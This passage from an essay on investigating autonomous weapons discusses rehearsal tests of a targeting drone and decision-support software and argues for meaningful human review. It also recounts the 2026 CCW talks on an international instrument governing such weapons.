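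The board should therefore keep the new recorder and require a guard to decide on each target. The ministry will object to the cost of 42 guards, and it can fairly add that an attacker might kill someone while a guard is looking at another screen. If the ministry refuses to pay, the board should refuse to approve the guns. The ministry could still use the cameras and loudspeakers to warn people and send a patrol. If it hires the guards, it has to test them with planted errors before anyone relies on their approval.

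### The attack drone without a data link

The army wants a drone that searches for military trucks without a radio link and destroys itself when it hits one. For the rehearsal, the test team parks an army truck on the range and a civilian lorry with a dummy at the wheel two hundred metres behind it. The drone flies past the truck and hits the lorry.

The investigators learn from the launch unit's records who sent the drone, where it could search and what it was supposed to attack. The explosion has destroyed everything that could have shown why the drone selected the lorry. The investigators therefore fly an unarmed copy with a recorder over the same two vehicles twenty times. It selects the lorry in three flights, all with low sun shining on the lorry's tarpaulin.

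This helps the engineers, who can now work on the fault. It would help less after a real strike, because the investigators could not put the same vehicles back on the road in the same light. They might learn how the drone tends to fail but not why it killed this driver.

A better recorder would probably not survive the explosion, and without a link to the drone, a person can decide on each target only before launch. The board can therefore only restrict the drone or refuse it. The ICRC wants states to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other targets can lose their military use before the strike, as in the ICRC's example of a bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use. A tank is not so easily put to another use. Investigators would also need less evidence to judge an attack on a tank, though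 they would still need to know whether civilians were nearby.

Limits on area and time are weaker than they look. A lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cover more than eight kilometres in ten minutes. If the army confines the drone to a square two kilometres wide for that long, a lorry could still enter after an officer had correctly reported the square empty.

On this evidence, the board should allow the drone to attack tanks and radars in a small area for a short time, with a second drone filming where possible, but should not allow it to attack trucks or people. The drone's crew leaves the choice of vehicle to software. The army may answer that soldiers have always fired at places they could not see, and Cottier remarks that people have used weapons without a live view of the target area since at least the catapult, but a catapult's crew still chose where to aim.

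The army has a better argument if it would otherwise shell the same road, killing more people and leaving little more evidence. The board might then reasonably allow attacks on trucks along a stretch of road that civilians have left, but it should require the launch software to enforce that restriction. Otherwise a lieutenant could change the target setting from "tanks" to "vehicles", and the army would soon be using a weapon that nobody has reviewed.

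### The targeting software with hurried reviewers

An army's decision-support system recommends buildings to bomb, and an analyst must approve each one. The test team disconnects the system from real operations and adds a school that the database still lists as a barracks, an error much like the outdated entry in the Minab case. An analyst approves the school as a target in 25 seconds.

The investigators identify him within an hour. He explains that the software recommended the building. The log shows that he read the summary but never opened the recent satellite image, which clearly shows a playground. The investigators can answer most of the questions about this imaginary strike, and the answers are damning because they show that nobody assessed the target.

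The board has to look at the pace of the work. The rules already require a human decision, so requiring one again would change nothing, and more detailed logs would only document the same failure. Suppose the army has twelve analysts who each work eight hours a day, and trials show that a proper review takes half an hour. They can review 192 buildings a day. If the software recommends 400 a day, the army must let 208 wait or hire thirteen more analysts.

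The board should reject the system at 400 targets a day. It could approve 192 a day if the analysts have sources independent of the database and catch enough planted errors. Commanders will object that a rocket launcher may fire at their troops while its file waits for review. They can move that file to the front of the queue, but if they may skip the review for urgent targets, they will label most targets urgent.

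The approval should also lapse if the army changes the conditions. If it halves the number of analysts or installs software that produces twice as many targets, the earlier rehearsal will no longer reflect how the system works in practice.

### The UN expert group's text

A treaty could require some of these checks. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts drafted "elements" of a possible new instrument.

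The July 2026 draft came close to imposing a design duty. According to the ICRC, it set "requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" for the operation and functioning of these weapons. The ICRC linked the requirements to the ban on indiscriminate attacks and did not mention investigations, but traceable and explainable weapons would also have helped investigators.

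The experts adopted a weaker text by consensus during the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that they removed all four of those requirements and the references to design and development, and narrowed the text from international law to humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening provisions that had wide support. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgement and that the text is not binding.

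These cuts removed the parts most relevant to the fence, because a text limited to humanitarian law does not cover a sentry post on a peacetime border. Human Rights Watch had earlier proposed a treaty duty to keep meaningful human control over the "use of force". The organization chose that term partly because it covers police operations as well as war.

The final text still deals with accountability. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that it contained "measures related to responsibility and accountability" (United Nations automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He also described a requirement that people can understand how a weapon's use and expected effects vary with the circumstances. That would help a commander before an attack, but an investigator needs to know what the weapon did and why.

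An earlier draft, which the experts discussed in March, recognised that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed that principle but argued that accountability requires meaningful human control.

### Two more years of talks

Governments disagreed about what to do with the text. Austria wanted to use it as the basis for negotiating a protocol, and complained that a few states had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. China and the United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that could win general agreement, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey did not want the text to lead to a binding treaty and denied that the references in it to human control created new legal standards,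 according to another transcript.

On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution urging the CCW's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for it and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

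The vote overstates support for a treaty, because "an instrument" need not be binding. Midway through the CCW's review conference in November, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If most of those states belong to the CCW, they are a large majority of its 128 parties, but the CCW makes decisions by consensus.

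Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to the news agency Khaama Press, which relied on Reuters. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, as its president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

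The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate for the experts to continue through 2027 and 2028. The Turkish news outlet Anews reports that the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, according to Anews.

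The experts could restore traceability and explainability to the text during those two years, though a single government could block the change. Their mandate concerns the application of humanitarian law, so even a strong instrument might not cover a police force. A ministry that plans to put armed posts on a peacetime border in 2027 will have to decide for itself whether to simulate a killing there first to test whether it could be investigated.
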